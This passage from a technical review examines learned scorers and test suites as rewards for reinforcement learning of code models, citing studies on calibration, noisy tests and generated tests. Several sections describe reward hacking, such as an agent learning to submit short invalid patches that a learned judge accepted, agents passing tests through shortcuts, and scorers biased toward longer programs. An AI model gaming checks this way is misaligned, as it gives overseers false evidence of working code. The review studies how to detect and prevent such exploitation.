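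The base-rate correction sometimes needs no new labels. Suppose a scorer's average on earlier data was 0.75 for correct programs and 0.50 for wrong ones, and its average on a new agent's programs is 0.55. If correct and wrong programs each still have the same average score as before, the new share of correct programs must be (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 20%. This condition fails if the new agent's wrong programs are mostly near-misses, which score higher than ordinary wrong programs. In that case the scores are least reliable, and the estimated share is too high.

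Correcting scores by group also works only if the group is known when the scorer rates a program. The language is always known, but the library version often isn't, as in the earlier pandas example.

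## What happens when a model is trained on the scores

A developer who knows that a score of 0.9 means only a 60% chance that the code is correct can adjust for the error. Reinforcement learning uses the score directly to update the policy, thousands of times, so the same error can affect everything the policy writes afterwards.

### From a score to an update

In the simplest method, called a policy gradient, the update is an average over the policy's attempts:

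```
update = average of  r · ∇ ln p(attempt)
```

Here *r* is the attempt's reward and *p*(attempt) is the probability that the policy produces it. Moving the policy's parameters along the gradient ∇ ln *p* makes that attempt more likely, and a larger reward produces a larger step in that direction.

Methods that compare attempts at the same task, including the one used with CodeScaler, replace the reward with an advantage:

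```
advantage = (r - mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

If four attempts at a task score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their normalised advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same advantages, because each is half the original score plus 0.05. The policy therefore learns the same from both sets, even though at most one of them can be calibrated. Normalising also removes the arbitrary constant that a scorer trained on pairs can add to every score for a task. It does not correct a wrong ranking or a distortion that affects some attempts in the group more than others.

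Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If four attempts all fail and score 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the last gets an advantage of 1.73. With test results as rewards, an attempt would get the same advantage if it passed and the other three failed. Test rewards for the four failed attempts would all be 0 and have no effect.

### Two scorers that select equally well

Shum and colleagues also used their two small early versions of SWE-RM, scorers A and B, as rewards. The two had improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points), but training with A improved the policy smoothly, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

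Scorer A's AUC was 0.095 higher than scorer B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, A gave successful attempts consistently higher scores than failed ones, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped. Shum and colleagues conclude that a scorer used for training needs to rank all attempts well and be well calibrated, as well as be able to pick out a successful attempt.

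The experiment shows that best-of-N gains are not enough to choose a scorer for training. It does not show that calibration made the difference, because ranking quality and most of the training data also changed. The table includes a third scorer, which Shum and colleagues call "poorly calibrated" and use in a later comparison.

| Scorer | Training examples | Successes to failures | Attempts by | Tasks from |
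|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2:1 | Several models | Several collections |
| B | 20,000 | 1:4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-rebench |
| "Poorly calibrated" | 5,000 | 1:2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-rebench |

A cleaner test would recalibrate B without changing its ranking, for example with Platt scaling, and then repeat the training. If training still collapsed, poor calibration could not be the whole cause. Shum and colleagues do not report this test.

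AUC is not an ideal guide either. Training depends on how well the scorer separates attempts at the same task, but the AUC was calculated over attempts at all 500 tasks together. Suppose a policy solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A scorer that gave every attempt its task's success rate would have an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.90, better than any version of SWE-RM. But all attempts at a task would have the same score, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

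### Gaps in the mathematical argument

Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for calibration, but their claim that a calibrated scorer gives the same expected update as the true outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure) is not true in general. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the attempts scored 0.7 succeed. But the update multiplies each attempt's reward by that attempt's gradient, and the gradients of successes and failures with the same score usually differ.

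To illustrate the problem, suppose a policy has only two possible answers and gives the right one 20% of the time, with a single parameter controlling the odds. The gradient ∇ ln *p* is then 0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for the wrong one. A scorer that gives both answers 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the policy's answers are right.

```
true outcomes:    0.2 · 1 · 0.8    +  0.8 · 0 · (-0.2)    =  0.16
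constant score:   0.2 · 0.2 · 0.8  +  0.8 · 0.2 · (-0.2)  =  0
```

Training on the true outcomes makes the right answer more likely. Training on a constant score has no average effect on any policy, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1 and the gradients of their logarithms therefore average to zero. The two updates match on average only if the scorer's errors are uncorrelated with these gradients, which calibration does not guarantee.

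A second claim, that miscalibration always increases the variance of the update and so makes training noisier, does not hold in general. Shum and colleagues split the update into a calibrated part and an error. The total variance is the sum of the two parts' variances plus twice their covariance, so their inequality holds only if the covariance is not too negative. For example, halving every score of a calibrated scorer makes the scores miscalibrated but reduces the variance to a quarter.

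Their derivation also uses the plain update, while their experiments normalise rewards within each group. With normalisation, halving the scores changes nothing at all.

Their argument about ranking is sounder. If a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one at the same task, the update favours the failure. According to work on chat models, the size of the gap between scores also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can make training very slow if its scores for the policy's likely outputs are too close together. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold, and a constant score makes it infinite. The proof covers rewards without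 group normalisation, which would stretch small differences but also magnify the noise in them.

### Tests, scores and both together

In their main experiments, Shum and colleagues compared four rewards, starting from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that they had first fine-tuned on agent trajectories. The policy made 16 attempts at each training task. The first reward used only tests, the second only SWE-RM's scores, and the fourth only the scores of the poorly calibrated scorer. The third combined tests with SWE-RM:

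```
passes the tests:       1 + score
finishes but fails:     score
does not finish:        score - 0.5
```

A passing attempt always gets at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the scorer cannot rank a failure above a success. The scorer's main effect is on groups where all attempts pass or all fail, since tests alone give no signal there.

The policy reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified with the combined reward, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With scores alone, it improved faster at first than it did with tests alone, but gained less later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the scores. They also tested the trained policies on four other benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench Mini contain issues from projects in several programming languages, SWE-bench Live has newer issues, and Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks.

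| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

A policy trained only on SWE-RM's scores did about as well on all four benchmarks as one trained only on tests. On the two multilingual benchmarks, each policy led once, by 0.3 points. The training tasks came from Python projects, so the policy trained on scores transferred to other languages about as well as the one trained on tests. These results do not show how well SWE-RM itself would judge patches in those languages.

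The combined reward scored highest in every comparison, but it beat tests alone by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead was 15 tasks out of 500. Shum and colleagues report one figure per reward, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Some of the gain may come from the combined reward's penalty for unfinished attempts, which the tests-only reward does not appear to have.

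The poorly calibrated scorer's deficit is far too large to be due to chance. But that scorer was trained on a twentieth as much data as SWE-RM and also had a lower AUC, so poor calibration was only one of its faults.

### CodeScaler against tests and earlier scorers

Zhu and colleagues report a clearer advantage for scores alone, using contest problems instead of repositories. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for 250 steps on the DeepCoder collection, whose 24,000 problems have well-checked tests. The averages in the table cover four benchmarks, and the last two columns show the larger model's results on an easy one (MBPP) and a hard one (Codeforces). All figures are percentages of problems solved with one program per problem.

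| Reward in training | Average, 8 billion | Average, 14 billion | MBPP, 14 billion | Codeforces, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 | 31.79 | 71.09 | 8.45 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 | 75.45 | 20.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.33 | 35.08 | 74.26 | 10.35 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 | 81.22 | 13.35 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 | 81.61 | 24.89 |

Training on CodeScaler's scores gave better results than training on test results, by 1.55 points for the smaller model and 4.23 for the larger one. The two earlier scorers did worse than the tests on average, mostly because of the hard problems. With the larger model, AceCodeRM was almost six points ahead of the tests on MBPP but more than seven behind on Codeforces.

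CodeScaler succeeded even though its scores are not calibrated probabilities. This suggests that scores can be useful for training without being calibrated, at least when the training method normalises rewards within groups.

The results also confirm that a reward model's success at best-of-N selection poorly predicts its success in training. The next table compares the two uses, with the 8-billion-parameter policy in the last column.

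| Scorer | Best-of-8 selection | After training on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, 8 billion parameters | 44.15 | 38.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7 billion | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 38.16 | 35.40 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 was second best at selecting programs but the worst for training. The smallest CodeScaler was the worst at selecting, but training on its scores gave better results than training on those of either earlier scorer. One reason may be that CodeScaler had learned from programs written by the base model being trained, whereas the programs in the selection test came from a different model.

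The gap widened when Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 synthetic problems without tests. Training on Skywork-Reward-V2's scores collapsed, as responses rapidly grew longer and the scores fell. The best version before the collapse averaged 30.98%. With AceCodeRM, the model got steadily worse. With CodeScaler, training remained stable and the model reached 39.60%, about one point more than without the extra problems.

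### What the safeguards contribute

CodeScaler's results depend partly on two safeguards, its syntax check and the softplus function. When Zhu and colleagues added both to Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average rose from 29.33% to about 32.0%. Replacing Skywork-Reward-V2 with CodeScaler, with the same safeguards, raised it by another 6.6 points. The safeguards therefore account for less than a third of the total 9.2-point improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not run CodeScaler without them, so it is unknown whether training would have collapsed.

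The safeguards limited invalid programs. In the runs with CodeScaler, the share of invalid answers peaked at 30% to 37% early in training, then fell to about 7% for the smaller policy and 1.3% for the larger by step 250.

Giving invalid programs a 0 can lead training to reinforce incorrect programs, because scores are normalised within each group. Suppose a correct program scores 12, a near-miss scores 10, and a third program does not parse and scores 0. The advantages are 0.89, 0.51 and −1.40, so the update makes the near-miss more likely. Without the invalid program, the near-miss would have an advantage of −1. If 7% of answers are invalid and errors are independent, 44% of groups of eight contain at least one invalid answer, so this can still happen late in training.

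Zhu and colleagues also kept a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and found that it helped stabilise training. Some recent methods leave this penalty out, and Shum and colleagues trained without it.

The last safeguard is to include training pairs in which the worse program solves a different problem. When CodeScaler was trained without these pairs, it gave programs that solved the wrong problem an average score of −6.87. When the pairs made up 30% of the data, the average fell to −14.85, and raising the share to 50% made little further difference. Zhu and colleagues measured this on a fixed set of programs, so the effect on a policy in training is unknown.

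The stricter labels had a mixed effect. A policy trained on scores from the version with the looser 70% rule averaged 37.94%, compared with 38.56% with strict labels. The looser labels did worse only on the MBPP and LiveCodeBench benchmarks, and did better by 1.1 points on CodeContests and 1.8 on Codeforces.

### How a policy exploits a scorer

A scorer that is right about most programs can still fail in training, because training moves the policy toward whatever raises the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a scorer errs than on whether the policy can find and repeatedly exploit the errors.

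Models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added such errors while training a model to write short Python programs. At error rates of up to 20%, its average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of its error-free result, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. Gupta and Joshi contrast this with an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker accepted a different trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

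Learned judges of code have shown the same weakness. In *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model replaces the test runner for coding agents. It reads the tests, the agent's patch and a known correct patch, then predicts the test report and a pass-or-fail verdict. In one version, the model predicted these without reasoning first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's trajectories became much shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the model accepted.

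When the judge wrote out its reasoning, training remained stable and raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.0% to 55.0%. In a comparison on 4,000 training examples, reasoning had increased the judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. The full version of the judge was still wrong about a quarter of the time, but the policy did not learn to exploit those errors during the run.

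Verifiers that reason can still be exploited, and the problem can take much longer to appear. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned verifier for mathematics was highly accurate on fixed answers. But after about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose well above those of GPT-4o, the reference, and training later collapsed. The same model without the fine-tuning did not have this problem.

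CodeScaler has at least one bias, toward longer programs, that a policy might exploit. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which the highest-scoring program was wrong. These wrong programs were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups. In one example, a short correct program scored 3.97 and a longer one that solved the opposite problem scored 7.53. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a related exploit outside code, in which a policy learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features when three determined the decision.

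Zhu and colleagues extended one run from 250 to 650 steps to look for such exploitation. CodeScaler's scores and the share of correct programs both kept rising. This is good evidence that the policy was not exploiting CodeScaler on those problems, but a stronger policy, or the same one trained for longer, could still do so.

Developers can easily miss exploitation if they watch only the reward, because the reward keeps rising. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used in training. For code, that could mean running real tests on a sample of programs every few dozen steps.

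### Why CodeScaler beat the tests

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage to its graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or a fail. Results with another graded reward suggest that the extra information isn't enough by itself. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. The rewards took three or more different values in 77.5% of the groups that gave any signal. The policies learned faster at first than with pass/fail rewards, but the final results were no better. With one model, 40.9% of programs were correct after training on pass rates and 40.6% after training on pass/fail rewards. With another, the figures were 44.2% for pass rates and 46.4% for pass/fail. A program that passes most tests may use an approach that can never pass them all, so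 rewarding it may not lead towards a correct solution.

A scorer can beat a test-based reward without judging correctness well. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) examined diffusion models, which write a program by refining all of it at once instead of adding one token at a time. Replacing test results with simple static checks as the reward raised one model's HumanEval score from 53.9% to 67.1%. These checks inspect code without running it and provide very little information about whether it solves its task.

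The source of CodeScaler's training labels seems to matter more. Its training pairs came from the same 8-billion-parameter base model working on the same DeepCoder problems, and DeepCoder's tests supplied the labels. Zhu and colleagues then used CodeScaler on problems with weaker tests, where its scores still reflected what it had learned from DeepCoder's better tests. The table repeats the earlier comparison of CodeScaler with a scorer trained on KodCode's cheaper tests, and adds a policy trained on tests. All three policies had 8 billion parameters and were trained on rStarCoder, a synthetic collection.

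| Reward for rStarCoder problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30% | 29.44% | 13.19% |
| Scorer trained on KodCode's tests | 23.79% | 28.19% | 11.58% |
| CodeScaler, trained on DeepCoder's tests | 24.50% | 30.75% | 15.95% |

The KodCode scorer did worse than rStarCoder's own tests on two of the three benchmarks, while CodeScaler did better than those tests on all three. Good tests therefore still contributed to this result, at an earlier stage.

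This cannot fully explain the gains on the DeepCoder problems, where CodeScaler and the test-based reward rely on the same tests. CodeScaler's scores may have helped by distinguishing between programs when all eight attempts failed. CodeScaler also benefited from an earlier 250-step run with tests, which supplied its training data. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the policy trained with CodeScaler to one trained on tests for twice as long, so some of the advantage could come from the extra computation.

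Venkatkrishna and colleagues caution more generally that results after training also depend on the starting model and the training method. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards improved a Qwen2.5 model by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. SWE-RM and CodeScaler were both tested on Qwen3 policies, and neither set of experiments included a run with random scores to show how much those policies would have improved anyway.

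## Test suites as external verifiers

CodeScaler and SWE-RM were both trained on test results, so a mistake in the tests can affect a scorer, just as it can affect a policy trained directly on the tests. As the `middle` example showed, a test applies an exact rule, but it covers only the inputs it contains, and its result can be wrong if its expected answers are wrong.

### What a suite can miss

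Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list that has at least two distinct numbers:

```python
def second_largest(nums):       # correct
    return sorted(set(nums))[-2]

def second_largest(nums):       # near-miss
    return sorted(nums)[-2]
```

The near-miss fails only when the largest number appears more than once, so both programs pass these tests:

```python
assert second_largest([4, 1, 7]) == 4
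assert second_largest([10, 20, 30, 40]) == 30
assert second_largest([5, -2]) == -2
```

A test on `[8, 8, 3]` would separate them, because the correct program returns 3 and the near-miss returns 8.

A larger suite may still miss the error. If a generator fills each list with ten random numbers between 1 and a million, the largest number appears twice in about one list in 200,000. A suite of a hundred such lists would catch the error about once in 2,000 attempts. With numbers between 1 and 10, a single random list catches it 43% of the time.

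### Random errors shrink the reward

Suppose a test suite passes a wrong program with probability *a* (the false positive rate) and fails a correct one with probability *b* (the false negative rate). The expected rewards are then:

```
correct program:   1 - b
wrong program:     a
difference:        1 - a - b
```

With perfect tests the difference would be 1. If a share *p* of the attempts at a task are correct, the average reward is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*. Subtracting this average gives the expected advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

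```
correct program:   (1 - a - b) · (1 - p)
wrong program:    -(1 - a - b) · p
```

Perfect tests would give advantages of 1 − *p* and −*p*. Errors therefore multiply every advantage by the same factor, 1 − *a* − *b*, which shrinks the average update without changing its direction. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the factor is 0.7. As Gupta and Joshi note, dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor a little. If a quarter of the attempts are correct, it becomes about 0.68.

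*Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this factor *J* and advises developers to measure it early. Noise mostly slows learning if *J* is positive, but if *J* is zero or negative, more training will not help and may make the policy worse. *J* describes only the average update, so two suites with the same *J* can still give different results. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, two runs had a *J* of 0.3, but the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

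### When the same wrong program always passes

In real suites, some wrong programs are more likely to pass than others, but the derivation assumes that they all have the same chance. For example, the near-miss `second_largest` always passes the three tests above, while a program that returns the smallest number always fails.

Suppose 20% of a policy's attempts are correct, 10% are the near-miss and 70% are wrong in some other way. If the near-miss is the only wrong answer that passes the tests, the false positive rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. The table compares this case with random errors at the same rate. The average reward is 0.3 in both cases.

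| Program | Share of attempts | Advantage with random errors | Advantage if the near-miss always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Near-miss | 10% | −0.18 | 0.70 |
| Other wrong programs | 70% | −0.18 | −0.30 |

Training makes an almost-correct program less likely when the test suite's errors are random, but if the suite passes that program every time, training reinforces it as strongly as a correct one, and further training does not average the error out. Neither the error rate nor the average reward distinguishes the two cases.

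A checker error does less damage when it occurs only some of the time. In the earlier arithmetic experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which used the word "python", training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely when the checker accepted such answers only 80% of the time.

### An experiment with a leaky suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what persistent false positives do in practice. He preregistered the main experiment, fixing the questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting data. Two groups of runs used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One group received its rewards from MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, with different random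 seeds.

Zhang then tested the models on 292 other tasks, using larger suites for both groups. The models trained on the larger suites were ahead by 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74), well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. During training, however, the original tests gave rewards that were 8.37 points higher, which overstated the models' ability.

The small gap is less reassuring than it looks because both groups improved by only about two points over the untrained model. A true gap of 0.7 points would be about a third of that gain. The models were also small and the tasks short.

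Most of the false positives came from a minority of tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This check, which takes little compute, flagged 77 of the 250 tasks. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

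Some of these "false positives" were correct programs that the larger suite wrongly rejected. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives under written rules and found that 47.6% were truly wrong. The rest involved faulty extra tests, inputs that the task did not allow, differences of convention or time limits. Under his first set of rules, the share was 68.8%, and each revision lowered it. People can therefore easily mistake errors in a larger suite for the model's errors.

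False positives made up about the same share of the rewarded programs throughout training, and the untrained models were already making the same mistakes. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, then trained both for 800 steps in new runs, and again found no growth in that share. For the smaller model, the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage. A stronger policy might exploit this more effectively, but the experiment cannot settle that.

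### Errors in repository tests

Tests for repository tasks usually come from the project itself. A developer's change often includes new tests, but those tests reflect discussions and conventions that the issue text may leave out. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team therefore had a language model explore each repository and judge whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Against human labels, the judge's best F1 score was 95% for clear instructions but 81% for matching tests.

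Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to have such faults than tasks it solved often. So a low success rate can mean that the tests are rejecting correct patches, and a developer who selects the hardest tasks for training may be selecting broken ones. After removing the tasks the judge marked as faulty, the Qwen Team saw better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

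Repository tests also produce false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and searched automatically for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found such a patch for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

An agent can also pass the tests by taking a shortcut instead of solving the task. The Qwen Team trained one agent on test results alone, and another with a monitor that reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut in the trajectory. The team updated the monitor as new shortcuts appeared. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last column is the sum of the other two.

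| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The agent trained with the monitor scored almost eight points lower on the tests, but it solved far more tasks without a detected shortcut. Some of that gain may be overstated, because the same kind of monitor was used to penalize shortcuts during training and to count them at the end. If the agent had learned shortcuts that the monitor missed, those solutions would be counted in the first column.

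### Environments, dependencies and unstable results

A test verdict also depends on the computer that runs the test, because the program needs the right language version and libraries, and enough memory and time. This dependence can help when nobody has stated the library version. In the earlier pandas example, a scorer needed to know the version to choose the right divisor for a date, but a test runs whichever version is installed. The verdict applies only to that version, so a project that supports both pandas 2 and pandas 3 has to run its tests under each.

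In Go, a missing dependency can produce a persistent false negative. A Go project lists the versions of the modules it uses, and some test runs download them. Developers may block network access so that an agent cannot look up the answer, but they must then store every module beforehand. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) stored only the modules that the reference solution needed, and deliberately chose tasks where that solution changed a module version. Of 15 patches that had passed with network access, six failed every time. All six passed once the researchers added the modules those patches used.

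Such failures seem to be less common in ordinary tasks. When Ding and colleagues blocked the network for 59 accepted Go patches from a broader sample, all still passed. The true failure rate could still be as high as 4.95% at 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate of 3% would have taken 99 patches without a failure. On one other Go task, even the reference solution failed without the network. Four JavaScript tasks gave incomplete results because their tests needed more than 8 gibibytes of memory.

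Even in a fixed environment, a test may pass on one run and fail on the next. In Python, for example, `list(set(names))` can return the same names in a different order each time the program starts. A test that expects a particular order will sometimes reject a correct program. Tests that depend on the clock, random numbers or other programs can be unstable too.

Rare random failures add up because a program usually has to pass every test. If each of 100 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the suite rejects 9.5% of correct programs. Rerunning a failed test helps with these random failures, but not with failures caused by a missing module.

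Ding and colleagues rebuilt the test environments and repeated 1,929 evaluations from the archive of a self-improving coding agent. The majority verdict of three runs changed in only 16 cases (0.83%), and the choice of the best agent version stayed the same.

That archive used tests from established projects, and tests written by agents may be less stable. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared agents' tests with human ones in open-source projects. Static analysis found signs of random behaviour in 5.2% of the agents' tests and 3.1% of the human ones, and file access in 4.4% and 3.5% respectively. Both are warning signs of instability, but only repeated runs can confirm it.

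### Tests written by models

Generated tests fall between a learned scorer and an external verifier. A model chooses the inputs and expected outputs, then an interpreter runs the tests by a fixed rule. Running the tests requires no judgement, but the model may give a wrong expected output.

Requiring a program to pass every generated test would therefore reject many correct programs. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead selects the program that passes the most tests, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write them. A single test from this model accepted 11% of wrong programs and rejected 39% of correct ones. Combining 100 tests accepted 16% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, which raises the factor 1 − *a* − *b* from 0.50 to 0.61. Some of these errors are surely persistent, because if the model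 misunderstands the task, all 100 tests may contain the same mistake.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with ArmoRM, a general-purpose learned scorer of the same size, on 100 candidate programs per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval Plus and MBPP Plus, which add more tests to the Python benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP.

| Author of the programs | Benchmark | Random choice | ArmoRM | CodeRM-8B's tests |
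|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | HumanEval Plus | 53.6 | 62.2 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval Plus | 83.0 | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama3-8B | MBPP Plus | 49.2 | 48.4 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MBPP Plus | 71.6 | 69.0 | 75.2 |

ArmoRM was not made for code, so the comparison favours the tests. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) included a scorer trained for code. The study assembled programs of varying quality, usually five per problem, and ranked them by the share of the benchmark's own tests they passed. The next table shows how often each method put the best program first and the worst last. Guessing would give about 20%.

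| Method | HumanEval, best first | HumanEval, worst last | MBPP, best first | MBPP, worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests by o3-mini | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Ten tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| AceCodeRM, 32 billion parameters | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| Nemotron-4 reward model, 340 billion | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |

The learned scorers were about as good as Qwen2.5-Coder's tests at finding the best program, and better on MBPP. They were much worse at finding the worst program, which matters mainly for training. The comparison favours tests somewhat, because the correct ranking is based on the share of tests passed. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gaps may have changed.

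Writing more tests helped the stronger models most. Ficek and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-R1 wrote 25 tests instead of 5, its tests ranked the best HumanEval program first 91.6% of the time, up from 78.4%. Qwen2.5-Coder improved only from 77.5% to 81.8%.

Every model tried did worse when it was shown a candidate program before writing the tests. The models tended to treat the program as correct, even when the prompt warned that it might not be. A model shown the near-miss `second_largest` might copy its output into a test that expects 8 for `[8, 8, 3]`. The near-miss would pass that test, and the correct program would fail it.

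A model can also write checks that apply to a whole benchmark instead of one task. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a language model reads labelled answers, writes one to six small Python functions to tell good answers from bad ones, then revises the functions after seeing which answers they misjudged. On LiveCodeBench, revision raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's functions from 47.4 to 79.6. The same functions scored 78.7 on another model's answers to the benchmark. Revision did not improve the functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The method also needs labelled answers, which for code usually come from existing tests.

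### Training one model to write programs and tests

Reinforcement learning can improve the tests a model writes. But if a test earns a reward whenever all the correct programs pass it, the model can succeed by writing tests so easy that wrong programs pass too.

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, reward a test for distinguishing better programs from worse ones. They use mutual information, which measures how much a test result tells you about a program's quality. The quality measure is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. Suppose there are four programs, two of which pass every trusted test and two of which pass none:

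| Programs that pass the new test | Simple reward | Mutual information | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the two correct ones | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One correct and one wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the two wrong ones | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The last test gets no reward because its results, though informative, favor incorrect code. Nunez and Najafirad also remove tests that repeat another test's input or its pattern of passes and failures.

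CoVer trains a single model to write both programs and tests. The 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 35.9% of problems on five benchmarks, up from 30.2% before training. Training it only to write programs gave 33.5%, and using the simple reward for tests gave 33.9%. Two separate CoVer runs differed by 0.6 points, so the two-point gain over the simple reward is probably not due to chance.

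It is less clear that the tests themselves became better at selecting programs. Using generated tests to select among eight candidates raised the original model's score from 30.2% to 39.0% and CoVer's from 35.9% to 42.5%. Nunez and Najafirad take CoVer's higher final score as evidence of better tests, but selection added fewer points for CoVer than for the original model. CoVer's better programs could explain its higher score. The method also relies on trusted tests for every training task and on stable results, so it cannot make up for the lack of a good suite.

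### Finding and repairing the errors

A failed test produces evidence that a person can check: the input, the expected answer and the program's actual result. Zhang could therefore sort his 2,821 disputed programs into real bugs and faulty tests. A scalar score comes with no comparable evidence. A reasoning verifier produces an explanation, but a reader still has to decide whether that explanation is sound.

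A learned scorer can be as reproducible as a test. With fixed weights and no random sampling, a scalar scorer gives essentially the same score to the same text every time. Changes in libraries or network access can alter a test's result but not the score, because the scorer needs neither. However, the experiments with altered code showed that a misleading comment can change the score, while comments don't affect ordinary tests.

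The largest practical difference is that a test suite is easier to repair than a learned scorer. Adding a test on `[8, 8, 3]` closes that gap for every program and every policy, without affecting any other task. According to Zhang's figures, repairing the suites of 18 of his 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. The tasks with weak suites were largely the same for all three model families, so one repair would help all three. A scorer has no single rule to edit, and while more training examples may correct one error, they can also change scores on unrelated programs. Training on near-misses did not help the smallest Aletheia verifier recognise them.

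Repairs to tests can also go wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference patch. Running each new test on a known correct program catches this fault, but a test that accepts that program may still reject other valid solutions.

Learned judges can help find errors that tests miss. In an exploratory part of his study, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs that had passed the original tests, without running them. The small models in his training experiment had written these programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated wrong programs from correct ones with an AUC of about 0.9, compared with about 0.65 for a method that used only code length.

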